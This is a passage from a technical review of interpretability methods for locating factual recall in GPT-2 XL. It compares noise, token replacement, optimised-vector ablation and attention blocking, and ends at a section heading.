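Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise itself causes part of the difference between the results of noising and token replacement. GPT-2 never received noised embeddings in training, so they may disrupt how its layers normally work together. If they do, a restoration effect in a noised run is poor evidence of how the model recalls a fact from ordinary text.

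### How far noise moves an embedding

Some arithmetic shows how unusual the noised input is. GPT-2 XL represents each token as a vector of 1,600 coordinates. Suppose that each coordinate is normally distributed across the vocabulary, independently of the others, with mean zero and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Real embeddings are less regular, so the figures below describe an idealised space rather than GPT-2 XL itself.

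In this space a token lies about $\sqrt{1600}\,\sigma = 40\sigma$ from the mean. The usual noise adds a vector about $120\sigma$ long. Because the squared lengths add, the noised vector is about $126\sigma$ long, which puts it 3.2 times as far from the mean as a real token. Its cosine with the original is 40/126, or 0.32. The distance of real tokens from the mean varies by only about $0.7\sigma$, so none would come near $126\sigma$.

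The original token is still easy to identify. The noised vector contains the full $40\sigma$ along the token's own direction, which is about 13 times the noise's standard deviation of $3\sigma$ in any one direction. For another token to be a closer match, the noise would have to push the vector more than $28\sigma$ towards it, or 9.4 standard deviations. This would practically never happen, even with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

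| Noise, in standard deviations | Distance from the mean (real token = 1) | Cosine with the original token | Signal, in noise standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 40 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 20 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 13 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 0.20 | 8 |

In the idealised space, a program with access to the embedding table could recover all the information about the subject that Park and Jo describe the noise as removing. The model may still be unable to use that information, because its weights were trained on vectors that point in the usual directions. Lu and colleagues' results in Qwen3 fit this account. Increasing the noise from one standard deviation to two almost quadrupled the average drop in logit difference, although by this calculation the token can be clearly identified at both noise sizes.

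Real embeddings break these assumptions. Related tokens lie close together, which makes them easier to confuse. If two embeddings had a cosine of 0.8, noise of only 4.2 standard deviations toward one would make the other look like it, though the chance of that is still roughly 1 in 80,000. Real embeddings also vary much more in some directions than in others. Unlike the covariance-matched noise that Meng and colleagues also tried, the usual noise is equally strong in every direction, including those in which real tokens hardly differ. In this respect, the noised vector is even less like a real embedding than the calculation suggests.

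### What layer normalisation does next

Each attention layer and MLP in GPT-2 reads the residual stream through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Ignoring the learned scale and shift, this shrinks the noised vector to normal length. In the vector that the first layer receives, the part that comes from the token therefore has a length of about 12.6 instead of 40, in units where each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1.

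A hypothetical neuron detects "Tower" by firing when its input along that token's direction exceeds 20. On ordinary text the token gives 40, so the neuron fires. After noise it gives 12.6, give or take about 1, so the neuron does not fire. That value is still overwhelming evidence for "Tower", since unrelated tokens give about 0, give or take 1, but it has no effect because the neuron's threshold is fixed.

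Noise can disrupt attention more. An attention head scores how well the query at one position matches the key at each other position, and softmax turns the scores into weights. For example, the correct match might score 6 while 15 other positions score 0.

| Tokens with noise | Score of the correct match (illustrative) | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 96% |
| One of the two | 1.9 | 31% |
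| Both | 0.6 | 11% |

The score depends on the product of the two vectors, so noise on one cuts it to about a third and noise on both cuts it to a tenth. (The table leaves out the random scores that the noise adds.) The usual procedure adds noise to every token of the subject in a factual prompt, so a head that gathers "E", "iff" and "el" into "Tower" would have noise on both vectors, as in the bottom row. This would make the early layers, where the model puts a name together, especially vulnerable to noise.

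Normalisation changes only each layer's input, so the residual stream keeps its excess length. A restored clean MLP output has its normal size, but the stream it joins may be up to three times too long. The next normalisation then shrinks the restored output along with the rest of the stream. This should weaken restoration effects under noise, mainly in early layers, before other components have added much to the stream, so it can't explain why noise gives the higher peak in GPT-2 XL.

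### Attention heads in the indirect-object task

Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of disruption inside GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary, a task known as indirect object identification. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out which attention heads the model uses for this. Three kinds matter here:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and mark the name as a repeat.
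- S-inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns later heads away from the repeated name. (The S stands for the subject of the sentence, John.)
- Name-mover heads act at the last token. They attend to one of the names, normally "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John" in 500 sentences, either by adding noise to it or by replacing it with "Mary". The replacement makes "John" the right answer.

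On clean sentences, the name movers' attention to "Mary" averaged 0.58. Replacement preserved this pattern, but with the attention on "John" instead. After noise, their attention was split almost evenly between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). Zhang and Nanda conclude that noise disrupts the name movers as well as removing the information they need.

The even split alone is weak evidence for that. If the second "John" were replaced with "Anna", the sentence would still be ordinary, but neither "John" nor "Mary" would be repeated, so a name mover that was working normally should favor neither name by much. The split could therefore be a normal response to missing information. Running the same measurement with a third name would test this.

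Zhang and Nanda got stronger evidence from a second experiment that restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine what the name movers do. On the normalised scale, where 1 means full recovery, the logit difference reached 1.04 after token replacement but only 0.49 after noise. The name movers' attention also returned almost to normal after replacement, but not after noise.

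The restored heads supply the identity of the repeated name, so losing that information can't explain this shortfall. Zhang and Nanda speculate that the noise also corrupts information that reaches the name movers by other routes. Alternatively, the name movers may also depend on something that the clean and replaced sentences share, such as a signal that some name occurs twice, and the noise may remove it. The shortfall would then come from missing information rather than abnormal states. Restoring the same heads in the "Anna" sentence would help distinguish the two explanations.

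The third anomaly is head 0.10 (head 10 in layer 0). On clean sentences it attends from the second "John" to the first, and Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that it helps the model. Restoring its clean output in the noised runs made performance worse. The effect was large enough by probability and KL divergence for Zhang and Nanda's procedure to class the head as harmful. It was also negative by logit difference, but smaller. They saw no similar effect with token replacement. The head's usual attention pattern also largely disappeared under noise, which fits the calculation above, since a head in layer 0 reads the noised embedding directly.

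These disruptions had only a limited influence on which heads the experiment identified:

| Measure | Heads found with replacement | Heads found with noise | Heads found with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Probability | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| KL divergence | 7 | 6 | 5 |

With logit difference as the metric, noise identified every head that replacement did, plus one more that also belongs to the known circuit. When Zhang and Nanda left the second "John" unchanged and corrupted the first mention of each name, the two methods identified the same five heads by this metric. A corruption can therefore disturb a model's internal workings and still identify the right components.

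#### From names to facts

All of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small on a task that requires no factual recall, because the answer, "Mary", is already in the prompt. The components studied are attention heads, whereas the dispute about factual recall concerns MLPs around layer 16 of the much larger GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative.

No published study appears to have run an equivalent test on factual recall. Researchers could measure how strongly the attention heads at the last token of "The Eiffel Tower is in" attend to "Tower" in the clean, noised and replaced runs. They could then restore the MLP outputs at "Tower" and see whether the normal attention returns.

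A further difficulty is that noise roughly halved the apparent effect of the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object task but raised the peak in the middle MLPs in factual recall. The same kind of disruption might occur in both tasks, but the result for the S-inhibition heads gives no reason to expect noise to raise the MLP peak.

Kulumba and colleagues examined the text that an 8-billion-parameter model generated after noise completely replaced the embeddings. In 6 of 10 test cases, the text contained nonsense such as repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags. The noise had a standard deviation of one, so by the calculation above the noise vectors were about as long as real embeddings. Noise can therefore disrupt a model even when it doesn't make the embeddings too long.

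They also inserted corrupted states into clean runs. Noised states moved the output further from the clean answer than corrupting the whole trigger had, while states from ordinary words moved it almost as far as corrupting the whole trigger had. This suggests that noised states contain something misleading and don't merely lack information. However, they warn that either method could produce nonsense when it corrupts the last token of the trigger.

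In Kulumba and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs was narrower with noise than with replacement by ordinary words. The median logit difference was about +5.5 for clean prompts, −0.9 after noise and −2.4 after replacement, giving gaps of about 6.4 and 7.9. This is contrary to their concern that a nonsensical baseline widens the gap and so inflates the results.

### Harmless and harmful departures

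An unusual internal state doesn't automatically invalidate an experiment. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) divides departures from the normal distribution into harmless and "pernicious" ones.

They first show how easily patching creates abnormal states, with an example that uses only two coordinates. Suppose the normal states for one class fill a disc of radius $r$. One real state lies at the right-hand edge, at $(r, 0)$ from the centre, and another at the top, at $(0, r)$. Copying the first coordinate of the first state into the second gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

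$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2} = 1.41\,r$$

The new state lies outside the disc, although both of its coordinates came from real states. If the states fill the disc evenly, this happens for a little under 10% of random pairs. Grant and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

A departure is harmless to a layer's computation if the layer ignores it. If a change $v$ lies in the null space of a weight matrix $W$, meaning that $Wv = 0$, then

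$$W(h+v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and the output stays the same. The excess length of a noised embedding is harmless to GPT-2's first layer in a similar way, because layer normalisation removes it. The change of direction is not.

To illustrate the pernicious case, Grant and colleagues built a toy network with three hidden units that sorts inputs into classes A and B. They patched it by adding the average difference between the two classes to a class-B state, and the answer changed to A, as intended. But for one of the two class-B inputs, the change came entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive on every normal input. An experimenter who looked only at the answer would think the patch had used the network's normal way of producing A.

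Such a change can also stay dormant. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produced class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others. A researcher who tested only the contexts that produced class A would have seen no problem.

Whether leaving the normal distribution is a problem depends on what the experiment is meant to show. Suppose restoring ten MLP outputs in a noised run brings back "Paris" partly through components that the ordinary prompt never activates. The clean outputs would still be sufficient to restore the answer in that run, but it would no longer follow that the model normally recalls the city in those MLPs, as the localization hypothesis requires.

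Grant and colleagues measured departures from normal states under three kinds of intervention, but they didn't test Gaussian noise. For noise, they cite the attention patterns that Zhang and Nanda found.

### Mixed states after replacement

The disc example is a problem for replacement too, because a normal input doesn't guarantee normal internal states after the patch. "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" is an ordinary prompt, so every state in the corrupted run is normal. But in the restored run, the researcher inserts an MLP output from the Eiffel Tower prompt. The residual stream at "Temple" is then a sum of terms about Kinkakuji and a term about the Eiffel Tower, a combination the model may never produce on ordinary text.

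Restoring several layers mixes activations from the clean and Kinkakuji runs at more layers. With a ten-layer window, the inserted outputs are consistent with one another because they all come from the same clean run. However, they don't depend on the Kinkakuji states around them, whereas the outputs of the MLPs they replace would have.

With both methods, a restored run has the problem of combining states from two runs. With noise, the states in one of those runs were already abnormal. Token replacement keeps the corrupted run normal, so a researcher can at least trust the baseline against which the effect is measured.

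*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) gives a reason to expect that larger disturbances distort patching results more. It shows mathematically that the measured effect of patching one component includes interactions that depend on the states of other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, but are negligible if the model behaves almost linearly between the two. In GPT-2's circuit for the indirect-object task, interactions hid the importance of some components and exaggerated that of others.

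In the idealised embedding space, noise of three standard deviations moves a token $120\sigma$ from its clean position, while swapping it for an unrelated token moves it about $57\sigma$. This larger shift could well make interactions stronger under noise, and since interactions can exaggerate a component's effect, they might contribute to the higher MLP peak. This is a conjecture, because the relevant distances are between MLP outputs in the middle layers, and layer normalisation and about 15 layers of computation separate these from the embeddings.

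Some evidence suggests that mixing matters little for replacement, at least in one place. Kadu and colleagues combined outputs from different real prompts at the connection between an S-inhibition head and a name mover. Changing the first head barely altered the effect of the second, so they repeated the test on 24 new prompts. In all eight sentence templates, the interaction stayed within the limits they had set in advance.

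### Methods for flagging abnormal states

Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their interventions move the model's states. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, reports that its patches moved states by 1.5% to 3.6% of their length at layer depth 3 and by 5.3% to 14.3% at depth 25. The shift never exceeded 0.60 of the natural spread between prompts. The usual noise moves an embedding by about 300% of its length in the idealised space, although figures for embeddings and later states aren't strictly comparable.

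Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens* software automatically checks for abnormal patched states in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It computes each patched state's Mahalanobis distance from normal states, a measure that accounts for how much states usually vary in each direction. It flags states with a distance above 2 and classes a flagged state as pernicious if the patch changes the score difference by at least 10%.

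Both rules have problems. The two models Nadaf tested have 4,096 coordinates, so an ordinary state would have a distance of about 64 by the published formula. The first rule's limit of 2 would therefore flag almost every state, unless the software rescales the distance. The second rule treats a large effect as a sign of harm, but a component that matters also has a large effect. Nadaf reports no results for the check.

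Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can identify harmful states. They planted hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. An intervention could activate the pathways, but they were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to determine which patches had succeeded only because of them.

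Two common distance measures did badly at telling misleading patches from genuine ones. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it placed a success through a planted pathway farther from normal than a genuine one, where guessing would score 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.46, because the misleading patches tended to stay closer to normal states than the genuine ones. So the finding above that a noised embedding lies 3.2 times too far from the mean doesn't show that the effects measured afterwards are false.

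Their own method instead reruns the patched model while keeping each MLP neuron in later layers within its range on normal prompts with the same answer. If much of the model's preference for that answer disappears, the patch's effect depended on abnormal activity. When planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, this method scored between 0.82 and 1.00.

Liu and Chen then applied the check to models without planted pathways, copying whole states between real prompts, which is close to token replacement. In every model and task, 0.0% of the successful patches depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is the best available evidence that mixed states after replacement are often harmless, but it has a large gap because the check rarely detects abnormal combinations of neuron values. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the misleading successes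 when neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of their values was abnormal. The disc example would lead us to expect this second kind of abnormality.

The experiments covered subject-verb agreement, pronouns and indirect objects, but not factual recall or Gaussian noise, and the method monitors neurons only at the final position of the prompt. The same check could be run on GPT-2 XL after each corruption, with the clean middle-layer MLP outputs restored at the last subject token. This would show whether restoration after noise recovers "Paris" through neurons that the ordinary prompt doesn't use in that way.

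## Other ways to blank out the subject: zeros, averages and optimised vectors

A researcher can also blank out a subject by overwriting the name's embeddings with zeros, an average over many names, or a vector trained for the purpose. Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson compared several such methods in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. When they replaced the subjects of factual prompts with a trained vector, the MLPs at the last subject token looked less important than under noise, and a few late attention layers looked more important.

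Most of their paper is about ablation, which means overwriting one component's output in an otherwise clean run to measure how much the model's performance drops. Corrupting a subject is the same operation applied to the subject's embeddings, so it also requires choosing what to replace them with.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson point out that overwriting a state can hurt a model's performance in two ways. Deletion removes information that the state carried about the prompt, and spoofing inserts information that is wrong for the prompt. A spoofed model may treat the Eiffel Tower as some other landmark, or the inserted state may be inconsistent with the states around it, giving later layers a combination that did not occur in training. To find out what a component contributes, a researcher wants to measure deletion alone.

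Suppose a model stores the locations of only two landmarks, one in Paris and one in Rome, and a single component identifies which one the prompt is about. On a clean prompt, the model gives the right city a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The loss below is the KL divergence between the clean output and the altered one.

| What replaces the component's output (all numbers invented) | P(right city) | P(other city) | P(other words) | Loss |
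|---|---|---|---|---|
| A value that favours neither landmark | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.64 |
| The output for one of the two landmarks, drawn at random | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.01 or 0.99 | 0 | 2.25 |
| The output for the other landmark | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 4.50 |
| A value that confuses later layers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.55 |

The loss of 0.64 is the price of not knowing which landmark it is. Everything above that comes from spoofing.

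In a patching experiment, some spoofing is deliberate. A researcher who swaps in Kinkakuji Temple wants the model to answer "Kyoto". Spoofing is a bigger problem when the researcher uses the size of the damage to measure the component's importance.

### Total and partial removal

Li and Janson call a removal total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the original prompt, and partial if it isn't. By this definition both noise and matched token replacement are partial.

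Noise and matched replacement are both partial. The noised vector still contains the original embedding, and the choice of replacement depends on the original subject, so anyone with the list of pairs could work back from Kinkakuji Temple to the Eiffel Tower. The model doesn't have this list, but the definition covers all the information in a state, whether or not the model can use it.

| Method | What goes in | Removal | Main risk of spoofing |
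|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | A vector of zeros | Total | A value the component may never produce |
| Mean | The average over many prompts | Total | An average that resembles no real case |
| Resampling | The state from a randomly drawn prompt | Total | Another subject, perhaps in a clashing sentence |
| Noise | The original embedding plus random numbers | Partial | A vector unlike any real embedding |
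| Matched replacement | The state from a chosen partner prompt | Partial | Another subject with its own answer |
| Optimised constant | A vector trained to keep the loss low | Total | Whatever training could not avoid |

The toy model shows that partial removal can do more damage than total removal. It has only two landmarks, so anyone who sees the output for Rome's landmark can infer that the original was the one in Paris. The swap therefore hides nothing in principle, but the damage is 4.50, compared with 0.64 for the value that favours neither landmark.

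Matching the structures of the two prompts still helps, because it keeps the inserted state consistent with the rest of the sentence. If the structures differ, a state taken from a name's position may be inserted at a verb's position, and nearly every position then receives a state that doesn't fit.

#### Zeros and means

A transformer doesn't inherently treat zero as missing information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model, and repeats its main zeroing experiments using mean values instead as a check. A survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), warns that zeros can cause disruptions that don't occur naturally in the model. Training with dropout, which randomly sets components to zero, would teach a model to treat zero as missing information, but it would also produce a different model, probably one that spreads each job over more components.

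Zeros can also make a result look too good. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested the components that its method identified as necessary for a prediction. Replacing those components with zeros, means or resampled values gave results within seven points of each other. When the paper instead kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. The zeros had also deleted the components that work against the answer.

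If the model's output depends linearly on the state, in a way unrelated to the state's own value, the mean is the constant replacement that gives the smallest squared error. But later layers are far from linear. If the states for different landmarks formed a ring, their mean would lie in the empty centre, away from all of them.

### The optimised constant

Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least damage. Write $M(x)$ for the model's normal output on prompt $x$, and $M(x,a)$ for its output when the researcher sets the chosen state to $a$. With a loss $L$ that measures how far apart two outputs are, the average damage from $a$ and the optimised constant $a^*$ are

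$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M(x,a),\,M(x))\big], \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a)$$

No other input-independent replacement can have a lower average loss. A method that draws its replacement $A$ without regard to the prompt has an expected loss equal to the average of $g$ over its draws, and an average can't be smaller than the smallest possible value:

$$\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \ge g(a^*)$$

Replacing the subject with zeros or a mean is the special case in which $A$ is constant. Since $a^*$ contains no information about the prompt, any loss beyond $g(a^*)$ must come from spoofing. This argument fails for noise and matched replacement because their values depend on the prompt, so they could be helpful for each prompt.

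There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. In practice, the guarantee therefore depends on how well the training works. The constant also does not remove all spoofing, because a component that always carries precise information may have no value that stands for "unknown".

They compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. For the matched replacement, they changed the names at random and kept the rest of the sentence.

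| | Zeros | Mean | Resampling | Matched replacement | Optimised constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimised loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with matched replacement | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

The conference slides for *Optimal ablation for interpretability* argue that most of the loss is spoofing, because matched replacement removes less information than the constant but produces a higher loss. That holds for the average loss, which is about eight times higher under matched replacement, but not for the median component, where the two losses are nearly equal. A minority of components must account for most of the gap, probably those that carry the names, since inserting another name's state there steers the model towards another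 answer.

### Tracing facts with an optimised vector

For factual recall, Li and Janson used prompts from Meng and colleagues and similar ones from later work, keeping the facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. They trained on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest. On the test prompts, the right answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% after noise and 8.7% after the optimised vector replaced the subject's embeddings.

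They measure the restoration effect as the share of the lost probability that a restored state wins back:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; P(o) - P_{*,\text{restored}}(o))\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[P(o) - P_*(o)\big]}$$

Because of the maximum in the numerator, exceeding the clean probability does not raise a restored run's score. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.3 points and the vector lowered it by 21.9, so the same percentage corresponds to slightly more points under the vector. The points in brackets below are the percentage multiplied by the corresponding drop.

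| Outputs restored, five layers at a time | Noise | Optimised vector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at the last prompt token, highest effect | 20.2% (3.7 points) | 42.6% (9.3 points) |
| Attention at the last prompt token, average of windows centred on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% (1.3 points) | 1.7% (0.4 points) |
| MLPs at all subject tokens | 33.8% (6.2 points) | 35.2% (7.7 points) |
| MLPs at the last subject token | 19.3% (3.5 points) | 11.1% (2.4 points) |

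The attention results peak much more sharply with the vector. The highest effect, for layers 30 to 34, is about 25 times the average for the middle windows, compared with about three times under noise. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% on their own. Meng and colleagues had already found this late site using noise, with their ten-layer attention windows peaking around layer 32. The vector results confirm its location and narrow it down.

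With windows of nine attention layers at the subject's tokens, noise gave slightly positive effects from layer 0 to layer 30, whereas the optimised vector's effects were concentrated in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30. The effects in layers 0 to 5 are consistent with the idea that early attention assembles the subject's name.

The small positive effects under noise could come from components that carry only general information about the subject. An optimised vector may already supply that information, so these components would have nothing to add. The authors' slides give the example of "generic country" in place of "France". However, the dataset covers many relations, so a vector trained on all of it must also stand in for athletes and companies, which makes it closer to a generic subject than a generic country.

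### The MLPs at the last subject token

The comparison relevant to the dispute about MLPs is in an appendix. Restoring five MLP outputs at the last subject token achieved 57% of the effect of restoring them at every subject token under noise, but only 32% under the optimised vector. Li and Janson see this as some evidence against the idea that the last subject token is a uniquely important site in MLP layers 10 to 20, and suggest that earlier tokens of the name matter more than researchers had thought.

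Li and Janson's discussion doesn't show whether the middle-layer peak persists under the optimised vector, because it gives the size of the effect, 11.1%, but not the layers that produced it. That figure would fit either a low peak around layer 16 or a curve that is highest in the network's lowest layers. The effect at the last subject token falls by about two-fifths when the vector replaces noise. Zhang and Nanda also found a drop with token replacement, but theirs was larger, by a factor of two to five.

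The missing layer numbers also matter for interpreting the 35.2% at all subject tokens. Restoring the first MLP may mostly repair the subject's name, so if the restored window included that MLP, the figure would be weak evidence about where the model recalls facts.

This conflicts with Zhang and Nanda's results on token position. They found that replacement favours the last subject token over the middle ones more strongly than noise does, but Li and Janson's optimised vector favours it less strongly than noise does. The two alternatives to noise therefore have opposite implications for part 3 of the localization hypothesis. However, the two papers used different measures. Zhang and Nanda restored one position at a time and added up the effects over all layers, whereas Li and Janson compared restoring one position with restoring all of them together. Restoring them together also captures effects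 that the tokens of a name have only in combination.

The same numbers suggest that part of the noise effect depends on what the noise leaves of the subject's name. With the MLPs at the last subject token restored, the noised run ended 14.8 points below the clean probability, and the run with the vector ended 19.5 points below it. If training found the best possible vector, no replacement that ignores the original name could have come closer than 19.5 points, so traces of the name in the noised embeddings must have helped.

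I would not lean on this inference too heavily.

It assumes that the 8.7% baseline applies to these runs and that no other window did better than 11.1%. Training may also have stopped before finding the best vector, and using a different vector for each token of the name might have worked better than repeating one.

### Whether the trained vector is a fair baseline

Li and Janson train a separate vector for each component they restore, to minimise the gap between the restored run and the clean run. Each component is therefore tested with the vector that makes its own clean output help most. For instance, a vector could suppress the words that compete with "Paris", so that a small contribution from the restored layers is enough. This means that different components' effects come from different corrupted runs, whereas noise and token replacement use the same kind of corruption for every component.

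This makes low effects more informative than high ones. If a component recovers little even against a background trained to favour it, its clean output probably can't supply the answer without more of the subject. A component with a high effect may do less on an ordinary prompt than it does under these favourable conditions. The 1.7% for the middle attention windows is therefore stronger evidence than the 42.6% for layers 30 to 34.

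Nothing in the training keeps the vector close to real embeddings either, so it could be as unusual an input as a noised name. Li and Janson reply that almost any change to an internal state creates a combination the model has never produced, because the values of its neurons nearly determine one another. They instead judge a change by whether later layers respond as if they had received false information. That is a reasonable test, but a low loss doesn't guarantee that a vector passes it, because the vector might activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk but think it is small, because spare pathways would waste the model's capacity. However, GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones, which is a reason to take the risk more seriously.

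Li and Janson checked whether optimised constants can produce a behaviour from arbitrary parts of a model. For the sentences about John and Mary, they kept a small set of connections in GPT-2 small and replaced the rest with trained constants. Randomly chosen connections gave a loss of 2.723, and connections chosen by their search method gave 0.176. On the greater-than task, the losses were 0.900 and 0.029. So the constants don't produce the behaviour by themselves, although they helped the random connections somewhat, since using means instead of trained constants gave those connections a loss of 4.529 on the first task. Li and Janson ran no such control on factual recall. One such control could train a vector while restoring MLP outputs from an unrelated fact.

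The best sign that the method tracks real mechanisms comes from the hand-built circuit for the sentences about John and Mary. Under the optimised constant, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-built circuit's. Under the other methods, automated searches found smaller circuits with losses 84% to 85% lower. If the hand-built circuit is right, the optimised constant gives a fairer measure of it. But the gap would also narrow if the constants made up for missing parts.

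Factual recall has no such circuit to compare with. A sharper map would be more accurate only if recall is concentrated in a few layers, which is disputed.

### Later use of the method

Researchers have used the optimised constant mainly to find circuits. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) includes it as an option and computes one vector per component in advance, with up to 1,000 training steps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same benchmark but fills in the excluded parts with states from matched prompts for every method it compares. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (November 2026) lists the choice between zeros, means, resampled values and optimised values among the decisions that change results but that researchers often don't state.

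None of these studies traces factual recall with an optimised vector. Li and Janson compared their vector only with noise, and no later work appears to have tested noise, token replacement and an optimised vector on the same facts. PairedFacts would allow this comparison, but its 145 pairs are a small set for training a 1,600-coordinate vector for every window of layers.

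## Checks from blocked attention, traced paths and edited weights

Noise, token replacement and optimised vectors all damage the subject first, and the choice between them affects how important the MLPs at the last subject token appear. Researchers can avoid this choice by leaving the prompt intact and interfering with the model's computation instead. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts, all of which the model completed correctly.

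### Blocking attention to the subject

Information can move from the subject to the end of the prompt only through attention. A researcher can block this movement by setting a head's score for a position to minus infinity, which gives that position a weight of zero. The head can still attend to every other position.

Geva and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to one group of positions at a time, in nine adjacent layers of GPT-2 XL or five of GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject.

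Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to facts, because GPT models rely heavily on the first position of a prompt, whatever word is there, and that word often belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first position unblocked, blocking the rest of the subject cut the probability by up to 40%.

They then blocked every subject token except one in GPT-2 XL. The model usually still gave the answer if the last subject token stayed readable, but the answer's probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if that token was blocked. This is good evidence for the position part of the localization hypothesis, because the test requires neither a corrupted name nor a second subject.

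The MLPs at "E" and "iff" can matter even if the prompt's last token never attends to those positions, because attention can carry their outputs to "Tower" first. This may help explain why Li and Janson recovered much more by restoring MLPs at every subject token than at the last subject token alone. Blocking attention shows which position the prompt's last token gets information from, but some of that information could have been computed at other positions.

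### What the MLPs add to the subject

To see what the last subject token's state holds, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, which the model normally applies only to the final layer's state. They looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", those at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".

They scored each state by the share of these 50 tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the last subject token, the share climbed through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the name's embeddings in GPT-2 XL, the share was 4.1%.

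Next they set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs at that token to zero. In the early layers, this cut the share of related words at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. This supports the claim about MLPs, but it places much of their contribution below the middle layers. Geva and colleagues conclude that factual associations are also spread across the early MLPs.

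The test has two weaknesses. The lowest groups of ten MLPs include the first MLP, which GPT-2 needs for almost any task. The drop also doesn't show whether the MLPs retrieve facts about the subject or identify the subject, because a model that could no longer identify Iron Man would also stop producing "Marvel".

Choe and colleagues repeated the zeroing test in newer models, and the results varied even within a family. Zeroing the early MLPs caused the large drop in LLaMA-3.1-8B, as in GPT-2 XL, but in LLaMA-3.2-3B the drop came from zeroing early attention. A version of DeepSeek-R1 built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen gave inconsistent results. By this test, the module part of the hypothesis holds less uniformly across models than the original experiments suggested.

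### How attention picks out the answer

When a state suggests "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark", the model must still select the attribute that answers the question about Iron Man. To find where this selection happens, Geva and colleagues examined what each layer adds at the last token of the prompt. They counted an extraction whenever the token this addition promoted most was the model's final answer.

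| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with an extraction by attention | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The same, with attention to the subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| The same, with attention to the other tokens blocked, including the last | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Prompts with an extraction by an MLP | 31.3% | 41.0% |

Attention does more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute. In GPT-2 XL, the answer ranked on average about 1,000th out of roughly 50,000 tokens in the subject's state before attention moved it to the top. This fits the mechanism Meng and colleagues proposed, in which MLPs retrieve many properties and later attention selects the relevant one.

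The weights of attention heads complicate the claim about storage. For 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights already link a subject token to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, one head in layer 37 links "iPod" to "Apple", and another in layer 43 links "Helsinki" to "Finnish" and "Chicago" to "Illinois". The links in that model were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

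If a late head supplies the link from "iPod" to "Apple", the earlier MLPs only have to pass on that the subject is an iPod. This resembles the alternative reading of the noise experiments, in which the middle MLPs identify the landmark and a later component links it to "Paris". But the evidence is indirect, because Geva and colleagues applied the heads' weights to raw token embeddings, whereas a head in a running model receives a state that many layers have already changed.

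### Tracing paths back from the answer

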